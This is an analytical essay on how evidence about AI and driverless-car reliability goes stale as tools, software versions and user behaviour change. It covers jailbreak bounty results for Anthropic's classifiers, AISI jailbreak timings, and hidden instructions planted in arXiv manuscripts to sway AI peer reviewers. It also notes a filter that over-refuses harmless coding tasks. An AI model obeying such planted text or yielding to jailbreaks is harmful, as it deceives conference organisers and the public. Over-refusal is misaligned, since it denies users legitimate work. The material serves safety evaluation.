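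Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. At least 40.6% had changed in this way silently, under the same identifier, and 370 had moved to a different host under the same name, with no mechanism to alert people who had already installed them. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine and doesn't claim that they were malicious.

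Of the registry's 21,643 servers, 21% had visibly changed, and most have only one published version. The true share that changed may be higher, because the registry does not record tool definitions and a server's owner can change what a tool does without leaving a trace there. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) points out that earlier security audits of such registries relied on single snapshots, including one of 67,057 servers in mid-2025. A single snapshot cannot show how long an audit's findings will hold.

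*ProbeID* (2026) sent identical requests to tools on 16 servers over several weeks. From day 22, seven tools consistently gave different responses from the original ones, yet every server reported the same version as at the start. A different response is not always a fault, since one of the seven tools reports current conditions and its answers should change. But a customer who checked only the version numbers would have concluded that nothing had changed.

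Liu and colleagues measured the effect of tool changes on agents. They collected 123 real servers with 1,272 tools, wrote 201 tasks for them, and had Claude Opus 4.5 change the servers in five rounds. It had to preserve each tool's original function, so a developer might have considered the updates harmless. Another model then scored the agents' work from 1 to 10.

| Model | Original tools | After five rounds of changes | Difference |
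|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | down 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | down 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | down 5.3% |

The three models performed almost equally with the original tools, so a test at that stage would not have shown that one coped much better with changes.

One task was to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai and add them to a travel plan. With the original ticket tool, the agent searched by city, found all the trains and got full marks. The tool's updated description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. Although the ticket tool could still search by city, these few extra words led the agent to look up the codes and search only one station in each city, and its score fell to 5.

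These changes were artificial, and the evidence from real updates is less clear. Liu and colleagues also tried 50 older versions of real servers, and GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower on them than on the current versions. This confirms that results depend on the version of the tools, but it does not show that updates make agents worse, since scores were better on the newer versions.

Like Daniels and Tudor, Pan and colleagues treat evidence as applying only to the exact configuration tested. They count an AI system's data sources and tools as part of that configuration. Ten tools that users can switch on or off allow 1,024 combinations, and each further tool doubles the number. If each tool also has an old and a new version, it can be off, old or new, so ten tools allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Supporting a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 1 in 1,000 separately for each combination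 would take a total of about 3 million failure-free demands for the 1,024 combinations and 177 million for the 59,049.

Testers can save a great deal of work if no failure depends on more than two tools. Six well-chosen combinations are enough to try every pair of the ten tools with both on, both off, and each on without the other. But some failures depend on three tools. For example, an agent might leak private data only if it has one tool that reads private files, one that brings in text from strangers, and one that sends messages, and it's possible that no single one of the six combinations includes all three.

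Evidence about rare combinations of tools also builds up slowly. In a service with a million conversations a day, a set of five tools that appears in one conversation in 100,000 comes up ten times a day, so collecting 3,000 demands would take 300 days. If each tool has a 5% chance of changing in any month (an invented figure), the chance that all five are unchanged after those ten months is about 8%.

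## Users who learn how to make a system fail

Someone who wants a system to fail looks for the kinds of demands that fail most often. Other changes in demand have different causes. The owner of a train-ticket tool updates it for reasons unrelated to whether agents fail, and people's uses of ChatGPT shift because their needs do. The new demands may be riskier than the old ones, but nobody chose them for that reason. For a person who sends only attacks, the average probability of failure on demand (pfd) hardly matters compared with the highest failure probability they can find.

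With chatbots, the usual aim is a *jailbreak*, a way of putting a request so that the model answers something its safeguards should block.

### One success in many tries

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The formula behind the zero-failure bound also gives an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once over repeated tries. If a system fails on 1 attack in 10,000, an attacker has a 1% chance of success after 100 tries, 9.5% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000. The same formula applies to people who mean no harm but ask again when they dislike an answer. If a chatbot endorses a bad plan 20% of the time, someone who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one endorsement.

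The formula can overstate the danger when someone repeats the same request. Suppose 1 request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. A randomly chosen request then has a 1% chance of working, and the formula gives 63% for 100 tries. But a person who picks one request at random and sends it 100 times still has only a 1% chance, because repeating a request doesn't change whether it works.

Attackers who learn cause a much larger error in the other direction. Suppose an attacker's first try has a one in a million chance of success, the second two in a million, and so on, because the attacker learns from each refusal something about what to change. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is then 39%. It would be 0.1% if every try had the same chance as the first.

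When users share a way to make a system fail, one failure can lead to thousands. Suppose 1,000 people each try 100 times to make a system fail, and each try has a one in a million chance of success. If they keep their results to themselves, the expected number of successes is 0.1. If the first person to succeed posts the method, everyone switches to it, and it works half the time, the expected number rises to about 2,400. The chance of any success is still just under 10%, but a first success would usually be followed by thousands more close together. The average failure rate over past months is therefore a poor guide to how often the system will fail in future.

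One discovery can spread this way because every customer uses the same model, and it can also affect customers who never attack anything. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* gives a jailbreak as the reason. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for all users because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

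### Anthropic's filters and the people who attacked them

The best public record of attackers learning comes from tests of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what to allow and block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. A person trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps, so a single answer would be of limited use.

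In the first test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions with one strategy. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months, and none succeeded. Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs, with a central estimate of 4,720 and a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found that a software error had let some text through after the filter had flagged it. The error was in the harness, but an attacker could have exploited it too.

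The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic built a lighter version and opened it to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a strategy that Anthropic judged to be a borderline case.

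If four successes were spread at random over seven equally busy days, the chance of all four falling in the last two days would be less than 1%. Learning is a likely explanation for the late successes, but they may also have come late because the eight levels took time to finish and Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day.

The result is consistent with the earlier clean record. Measured by time, 3,000 hours without a success are compatible with a rate of up to one success per 1,000 hours. The public challenge, which tested a different version, produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, so the filter failed even though the rate was within that bound. When other people can copy a failure, a low rate of first discoveries gives much less protection than a low failure rate usually would.

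Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the filters unchanged all week. But a universal jailbreak is a demanding definition of failure. Willison was disappointed by this definition when the challenge began, since a strategy that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps.

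Later tests used a looser definition. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The last column of the table applies the formula for k tries to the paper's counts.

| Version of the filters | Tries | High-risk finds | Finds per million tries | Chance of a find in 10,000 tries |
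|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 17% |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 8% |
| A cheap filter, then a costlier one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 8% |
| The same, with a check on the model's internal activity first | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 5% |

The trend favours the defender, and the newest version also refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the system of early 2025. But the evidence that the newest version resists attacks better is thin. If it were as weak as the oldest, 198,000 tries would produce 3.7 finds on average, and there would still be about a 12% chance of one or none. The versions are also hard to compare because the protected model, the questions and the rewards changed between some of them.

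No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third version, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. This difference matters more than any of the rates above, because it shows that the operational profile includes who is using the system. Testing by one group, however extensive, does not limit what a more skilled group will find.

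Getting past the filters can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. These drops are somewhat reassuring, but the difference between them suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

### Expert hours at the AI Security Institute

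AISI also measures how long its own experts take to defeat a system's safeguards. In February 2026 it introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Until then, jailbreaks had been getting harder to find. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse on the earlier system and over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, on the later one. AISI attributes the increase to extra layers of protection at several companies, including Anthropic's classifiers, and to faster repair of known weaknesses. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about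 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

AISI had nevertheless found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The gains were also uneven across subjects. Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended, and jailbreaks for other harmful requests on the same model often took much less time. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the research organisation FAR.AI's website, gives similar figures: about 10 minutes for less protected subjects, and from about 30 minutes to five hours across the latest models from different companies.

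In May 2024, getting a model to fail could take a few tries rather than hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that AISI tested four models with basic attacks, and that the models gave harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when testers made the same attack five times. If one success in five independent tries was enough to count, 90% implies a success rate of about 37% per try.

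An estimate made in 2024 would therefore have been far too pessimistic for some systems of late 2025. Reliability figures can go out of date in either direction, so a developer has as much reason to replace an old figure after adding strong safeguards as after its model gets worse.

### Patches and the record they erase

Developers can respond to a discovery quickly. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that in certain conditions let an attacker take control of a session or impersonate the user. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. Since May 2025, Anthropic has also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks that people find on public forums, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

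Patching quickly limits the damage from each discovery. If a published method causes 1,000 failures a day, blocking it after one day instead of 30 prevents 29,000 failures. A quick patch doesn't delay the next discovery, though, unless it also makes new methods harder to find. AISI notes that when anyone can download a model's weights, the developer cannot patch the copies people already have.

A patch also changes the system, so the old record describes a different version. Suppose one of 200,000 attacks on a system succeeds, and the developer blocks the method that worked. Removing that failure from the count would not justify a claim of 200,000 attacks without a success, because nobody made those attacks on the patched system, and the people who chose them were looking for weaknesses in the old one. Replaying them would show only that old attacks fail. OpenAI does this kind of replay for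 GPT-6 Astra, checking it against jailbreaks from earlier periods of testing. It also ran new rounds of automated attacks, which are better evidence about methods nobody has used yet, and says that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Stricter safeguards can raise the rate at which a system wrongly refuses requests. Anthropic trained a new filter to fix the jailbreak behind the Fable 5 ban, and The Decoder reports that the filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. A programmer whose ordinary request keeps getting refused may reword it until it passes, and so unintentionally learn how to get around the filter.

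### People who only want a good result

Many people adapt to a system because its decisions affect them. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions in manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv, aimed at any AI system used to help review them. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examines 18 such manuscripts. Some of the instructions were only requests for a positive review, while others were detailed frameworks for the evaluation.

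One defence was that the instructions were a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. The paper rejects this because the hidden text consistently favoured the authors, when a neutral instruction would have worked as well as a trap. It accepts that motives probably varied, from copying a trick without much thought to deliberate manipulation.

The 18 manuscripts don't provide a failure rate. Authors could remove the text before publication, so some cases may have left no trace. It is also unknown how many of these papers an AI system reviewed. Elsevier bans AI in peer review, while Springer Nature allows limited use if reviewers disclose it.

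*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) described the general problem ten years earlier as a game with two players. The Jury chooses a rule for accepting or rejecting people or things. The Contestant learns about the rule and may then, at a cost, change what the Jury sees to get a better result. The Jury wants to classify the original input correctly.

A hypothetical AI reviewer scores papers from 0 to 99 with perfect accuracy, as long as nobody tries to influence it. A conference receives ten papers at each score and wants to accept those that deserve 60 or more. Authors then discover that certain phrases raise the score without improving the paper. Each extra point takes a day of rewriting, and authors are willing to spend up to ten days to get a paper accepted. Every paper that deserves between 50 and 59 now reaches 60. The conference wrongly accepts 100 of the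 1,000 papers, so the failure rate has risen from zero to 10%, even though the reviewer and the quality of the papers haven't changed.

The conference can respond by raising the threshold to 70. A paper that deserves 60 can just reach 70 with ten days of rewriting, but one that deserves 59 would need 11 days, which isn't worth it. The errors disappear, but 100 good papers now need up to ten days of pointless changes each.

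This remedy works because a larger deception takes more effort. Hiding an instruction takes a few minutes however bad the paper is. If the instruction works, no threshold separates good papers from poor ones, so the conference has to remove the hidden text instead. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to compute a nearly optimal rule when the effort takes certain mathematical forms, but the general problem is much harder. Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, in which a model changes the data it is later judged on. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption in computer science, even finding a rule that no small change would improve is intractable.

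### Hours of effort instead of a rate

The effort needed to make a system fail determines who will try. Testers can measure this effort even when they cannot measure the probability of failure on demand (pfd), because they don't need to know in advance which requests attackers will send. They can also date the result. For example, AISI reported in December 2025 that an expert needed over seven hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one leading system.

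The average time attackers take to discover a way to make a system fail is a measure of the system's strength. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) combines that strength with the attackers' behaviour. If a discovery takes H hours on average and attackers spend A hours a month, they will make about A/H discoveries a month. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, attackers made one high-risk discovery against the newest filters in about 1,736 hours. Attackers with the same level of skill who spent 10,000 hours a month would make about six such discoveries a month. If attackers doubled their hours, the developer could double the forecast without repeating the test.

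These numbers are still uncertain. The person who made the one find took 30 hours, but the 1,736 hours include the time of everyone who failed. For the same test, a developer could quote one find per 1,736 hours and a critic one per 30 hours, a difference of almost 60 times. With a single success, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 4.7/1,736, or one find per 370 hours, which would mean 27 finds a month. Even that bound assumes that testers do not become more productive as the test goes on, and the public challenge of February 2025 suggests that they do.

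The number of hours needed to break a safeguard also depends on who is trying and what they can see. According to OpenAI, when AISI tested its safeguards against biological misuse, AISI had access to unreleased prototypes, models with some restrictions removed, and the reasoning of the internal safety monitors. Someone without this access would probably need longer, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert. Automated attacks may take almost no human time once someone has built the tools, so estimates in expert hours should also include the cost of computing.

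The most serious weakness of measuring effort is that it covers only the first discovery of an attack, while most of the harm may come from people who copy it. AISI's expert beat the earlier of the two systems in 10 minutes by finding and applying a vulnerability that was already public. The later system took seven hours because the expert had to develop a new method. If someone published that method, the next attacker might need only minutes to beat the same system, unless the developer had already blocked the method.

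## Waymo's driving record across software versions and cities

Road crashes are easier to count than jailbreaks, because operators of driverless cars know how far their vehicles have travelled and, in the United States, must report crashes to the government. Their records therefore offer a better test of whether old evidence stays valid as a system changes. The largest detailed record comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas.

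Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, had calculated how far driverless cars would need to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the zero-failure bound gives

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. A single death during the test would raise that distance to about 435 million miles.

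Waymo's total is now close to 275 million miles, but the company gives no separate figure for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage still too small for a meaningful comparison. The calculation assumes that every mile tests the same car under the same conditions, while Waymo's miles come from many software releases, different hardware and a changing mix of cities.

### The comparison with human drivers

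For more common outcomes, Waymo has enough miles to compare its cars with people.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The figure for serious injuries is based on about three crashes, whereas average human drivers would have had about 58. A count that small could be misleading by chance, but the 95% range for the reduction is still about 85% to 99%.

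Waymo's researchers published the methods in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Scanlon and colleagues (2024) built the human benchmark from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the places where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. In 2024, Kusano and colleagues used this benchmark to assess Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, and in 2025 they used it to assess 56.7 million. Crash rates also differ within a city, so the current comparison gives more weight to human driving in the districts where Waymo drives most. The comparison cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

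Roughly 32% of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes for Waymo's cars would be about 74% instead of 82%, so their rate would still be well below that of human drivers.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It counted crashes that a person would normally report to the police and found that Waymo had 68% fewer per mile. According to Carrier Management (2026), the figure was based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, and Waymo was the only company with available mileage data.

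The results for single cities are less consistent. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes than for human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. IIHS also counted less serious crashes, which may explain much of the gap. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than for human drivers, though from relatively few miles.

### A changing mix of cities

Waymo's operations have changed a lot in a short time. EVMagz reports Waymo's mileage in each city up to June 2025, and subtracting those figures from the latest totals shows where Waymo drove in the following year.

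| Area | Share of miles to June 2025 | Share of miles in the next 12 months | Injury crashes per million miles, whole record | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 48% | 26% | 0.56 | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 31% | 30% | 0.67 | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 17% | 29% | 0.86 | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 3% | 10% | 0.52 | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | none listed | 5% | 0.81 | 87% fewer |

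Applying the weighted-average formula for the probability of failure on demand (pfd) to the city rates gives 0.64 injury crashes per million miles with the earlier shares and 0.69 with the later ones, an increase of 7%. The human benchmark rises too, so the reduction relative to it is 82% with either mix. The pooled figure changes little with the move into new cities because the highest city rate is less than twice the lowest.

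But driving conditions vary within a city, and the effects of other changes are harder to separate. Waymo does not publish a crash rate for each software release. Its comparison covers only surface streets because it has driven relatively few miles on freeways. None of the five areas gets much snow.

### Stopped school buses

In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars began driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. This is illegal because children may be crossing the road. Waymo explained the cause in a recall notice to the federal vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which published it as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

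Waymo's software already had a feature to stop its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on. The feature had not caused this problem in earlier releases, but that record did not ensure it would work safely after the update, because it depended on the predictions that had changed.

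Waymo rolled out the release widely in mid-September. Its monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then passed a bus. In October engineers noticed that such events had become more frequent and found the cause. Waymo installed a corrected version on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The formal recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, followed on 10 December. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

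The public learned of the problem from media reports. These led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A case in Atlanta then led the Austin school district to review video from its bus cameras. The district's bus drivers had not reported any of the violations, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

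The video showed 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. That is at least seven more than Waymo attributed to the fault. Five of the 19 came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about the software updates, according to School Bus Fleet, although some cars did not receive the fix until later that month. By late January the district had documented 23 violations, and Education Week (2026) quotes its spokesperson as saying that they continued after the recall.

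At least one of the later failures had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes how a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The recalled fault made cars move off without good reason, but this car moved off because a person gave it a wrong answer, so correcting the software's predictions could not have prevented that.

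These events didn't affect Waymo's crash rates because nobody reported a collision. Even if one had injured a child, the company's total of about 180 injury crashes would have risen by only one. The natural way to measure this kind of failure is per encounter with a stopped bus, but the recall report doesn't give the number of encounters. If Waymo's cars had met 3,000 stopped buses while the fault was present (an invented figure), the 12 citations would mean a failure rate of 1 in 250.

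School Bus Fleet reports that the Austin district recorded thousands of illegal passes of school buses in the school year, the vast majority by human drivers. But people also drive far more miles there than Waymo's cars do. Without knowing how often each group encountered school buses, the counts cannot show whether Waymo's cars were better or worse.

### Floods and freeway construction

Two recalls in 2026 concerned driving conditions on which the crash comparison provides little or no evidence. On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road it could not safely cross. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026) reports that the company recalled 3,791 vehicles. Each used either the fifth or sixth generation of its driving system. According to NHTSA (2026), the software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water.

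The incident happened in San Antonio, outside the five areas in Waymo's comparison. While Waymo worked on a permanent fix, it limited its cars' access to higher-speed roads where flash floods might occur, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*. The restriction meant the cars encountered dangerous situations less often, but they were just as likely to fail in each one.

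On 12 June Waymo reported another fault, affecting 3,871 fifth-generation systems. The cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving (NHTSA, 2026). The comparison excludes freeways, so even a perfect record on city streets would not have revealed the risk.

### Whether the cars were improving

If software updates steadily make the cars safer, pooling old miles with new ones gives a cautious estimate, because the average overstates the current failure rate. Checking whether the cars are getting safer requires measuring a trend, which takes more data than showing a large difference from human drivers.

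Pan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with older records from California. Between December 2017 and November 2019, four companies reported 479 disengagements during tests on public roads. A disengagement is an exit from autonomous mode, not a crash. For each company and month, they modelled the count with a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for events that happen independently at a given rate:

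expected disengagements = miles × e^(a + bt).

Here t is the month, a sets the company's starting rate per mile, and b sets how quickly that rate changes. Multiplying by miles keeps a company from appearing to get worse just because it drives more.

For Waymo, b was −0.021, a fall of about 2% a month, with a standard error of 0.011. This falls just short of significance at the usual 95% level. The standard error is valid only if the counts vary no more than they would under a Poisson distribution. Waymo had 224 disengagements in the period, or about nine a month, so under that distribution monthly counts would typically differ from the fitted value by about three.

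To check this assumption, Pan and colleagues squared the difference between each month's actual and expected counts and divided it by the expected count. They added up the results and divided the total by the number of months minus two, because the model has two fitted values, a and b. This figure, the dispersion, should be close to 1. For Waymo it was 2.03, so the variance of the counts was about twice what the model predicts. The standard error must therefore be multiplied by √2.03, or about 1.4, which raises it to 0.016.

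| Company | Disengagements | Dispersion | Estimated change per month | 95% range after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.03 | down 2.1% | down 5.1% to up 1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.09 | down 7.0% | down 9.1% to down 4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 2.99 | down 13.6% | down 20% to down 6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 1.12 | up 0.8% | down 3.6% to up 5.5% |

Disengagements per mile clearly fell over time at Cruise and Pony AI. Waymo may have improved as well, but its data are also compatible with no change or slightly worse performance. Pan and colleagues suggest that changes in the fleet or its routes could have caused the extra variation. Their correction widens the range but does not identify the cause.

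These data are old, and a falling disengagement rate doesn't prove that cars became safer, because a car can behave dangerously without anyone taking over. The point about dispersion still applies to Waymo's current record, because the company also uses a Poisson distribution for its confidence intervals. If those intervals were 1.4 times as wide, the one for the 82% reduction in injury crashes would still exclude zero by a wide margin. But with only about 180 injury crashes in the whole record, a 10% improvement from one year to the next could not be distinguished from chance.

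### A separate failure rate for each driving condition

Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, uses a more detailed method that gives each driving condition, such as heavy city traffic or rain, its own probability of an accident per mile. The method also estimates how much each vehicle drives in each condition before combining the conditions. Data from new miles updates both estimates.

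In Popov's invented example, five cars share five driving conditions. At the start, the assessor's belief about the accident rate in the worst condition is equivalent to having seen two accidents in 301 miles, or 0.66% per mile. The assessor also expects a car to drive 10% of its miles in that condition, and holds this belief as strongly as if it were based on 100 miles of driving. Each car then drives another 100 miles without an accident.

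The third car drives 45 of those miles in the worst condition. The accident probability there falls to 2 in 346, or 0.58%, because the miles were clean. But the car's estimated share of driving in that condition rises from 10 miles in 100 to 55 in 200, or 27.5%. Working through all five conditions in the same way gives these average accident probabilities:

| Vehicle | New miles in the worst condition | Before | After, using its own data | After, using accident data from all five cars |
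|---|---|---|---|---|
| First car | 7 of 100 | 0.23% | 0.21% | 0.19% |
| Third car | 45 of 100 | 0.23% | 0.30% | 0.26% |

The third car's estimate gets worse even though it had no accidents. A method that used only the total mileage would have improved both cars' estimates after 100 miles without an accident. The fleet average is 0.25%, which is too high for the first car and slightly too low for the third.

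Popov's preferred version, in the last column, takes the accident probabilities from the whole fleet but the mix of conditions from the individual car. Each car's estimate therefore uses data from miles that other cars have driven, without assuming that all the cars are used in the same way. A manufacturer could warn or withdraw only the vehicles at higher risk instead of recalling all of them. It could also estimate the accident rate in a new city by combining the fleet's rates with the expected mix of conditions there. For a condition the fleet had never driven in, such as snow, the manufacturer would have only its initial belief.

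The method hasn't been tested on real accidents. Popov looked for suitable data in American, British and German accident databases but found too little detail about driving conditions. The method also needs cars to identify those conditions correctly. It assumes a fixed accident probability within each condition, which is a larger problem for Waymo's record. The August 2025 release changed what cars did at stopped school buses but not how often they met such buses, so a better estimate of the mix of conditions would not have helped. An assessor would need separate estimates for each release.

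### The case for keeping old miles

Waymo defends pooling because recent miles make up most of the total and splitting the record weakens the statistics. It points out that researchers also combine systems from several manufacturers when they measure the benefits of technologies such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo uses a separate assessment before deployment, not the pooled crash rate, to decide whether a new release is ready.

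The record gives this argument some support. Nearly two-thirds of Waymo's miles date from the year to June 2026. EVMagz reports a 79% reduction in airbag crashes for the miles before that year. The reduction across the whole record is 82%, so the later miles must have had a reduction of about 83%, if the human benchmark stayed roughly the same. Results for pedestrians and cyclists have not worsened either. Waymo's summary of the study of 56.7 million miles reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists, and the latest figures are 93% and 86%.

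Updates also remove faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes a May 2025 recall of 1,212 vehicles with software that predated the 7 November 2024 release. The recall did not cover newer software. Pooling data from before and after such an update makes the current system look worse than it is.

Discarding miles driven on older software would leave much less evidence about safety. The software with the school-bus fault was the latest available for 11 weeks, from 20 August to 5 November 2025. At Waymo's average pace over the year to June 2026, its cars would drive about 37 million miles in that time. Even with no deaths, those miles would support only an upper bound of about 8 deaths per 100 million miles, more than seven times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. At that pace, reaching 275 million miles with one version would take about 19 months.

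Pooling releases can hide a bad one within a long good record. If Waymo's record came from 20 releases with equal mileage, and the newest was as dangerous as human drivers, the pooled reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to 78%. Looking at the newest release separately would reveal the problem quickly, since its cars would have about 13 injury crashes a week instead of two. But a similar rise in deaths would take far longer to notice, and a fault like the one with school buses might not cause any crashes.

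The pooled record is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they have operated. Predicting the next release's performance from that record also requires a reason to believe the release is at least as safe as earlier ones.

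## How much old evidence survives an update

Under the strictest rule, an assessor of Waymo's next release would start with no evidence. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and software systems that perform safety functions, assessors can count past use, which engineers call *proven in use* evidence, only if it concerns an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, report this rule and object that it is too harsh. They agree that after a change, the old record is no longer a sample of the process an assessor wants to predict, but in their view small changes rarely make a system much less reliable, so the record is still relevant. It is difficult to work out how much less relevant it has become.

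Other rules rely on a looser argument, that a new system is no worse than the existing one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) give two examples in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. French railway law requires safety after a change to be "at least equivalent" to what it was before, and American makers of medical devices can get simplified approval by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Littlewood and his co-authors knew of no case in which anyone had quantified their belief that a new system was no worse.

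### Starting from what an assessor can justify

In the early 1990s, British nuclear experts could not agree that the software protecting the Sizewell B reactor met its target, a probability of failure on demand no worse than 1 in 10,000. After a wider review of the plant, regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 instead. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes the informal reasoning behind such decisions and works out when it is safe. Because people were fairly confident of a strong claim, they treated a much weaker one as certain.

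Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior, meaning a probability for every range of values the pfd could take. Few assessors could defend a prior that detailed. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, they state only the beliefs they can defend and assume the worst about everything else.

Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a system's pfd is at most 1 in 2,000. Many priors fit that belief. The assessor looks for the one that gives the highest chance of failure on the next demand. Before the system has run at all, this least favourable prior puts 99% of the probability on a pfd of exactly 1 in 2,000 and the other 1% on a system that fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

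0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0105,

or about 1 in 95. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt.

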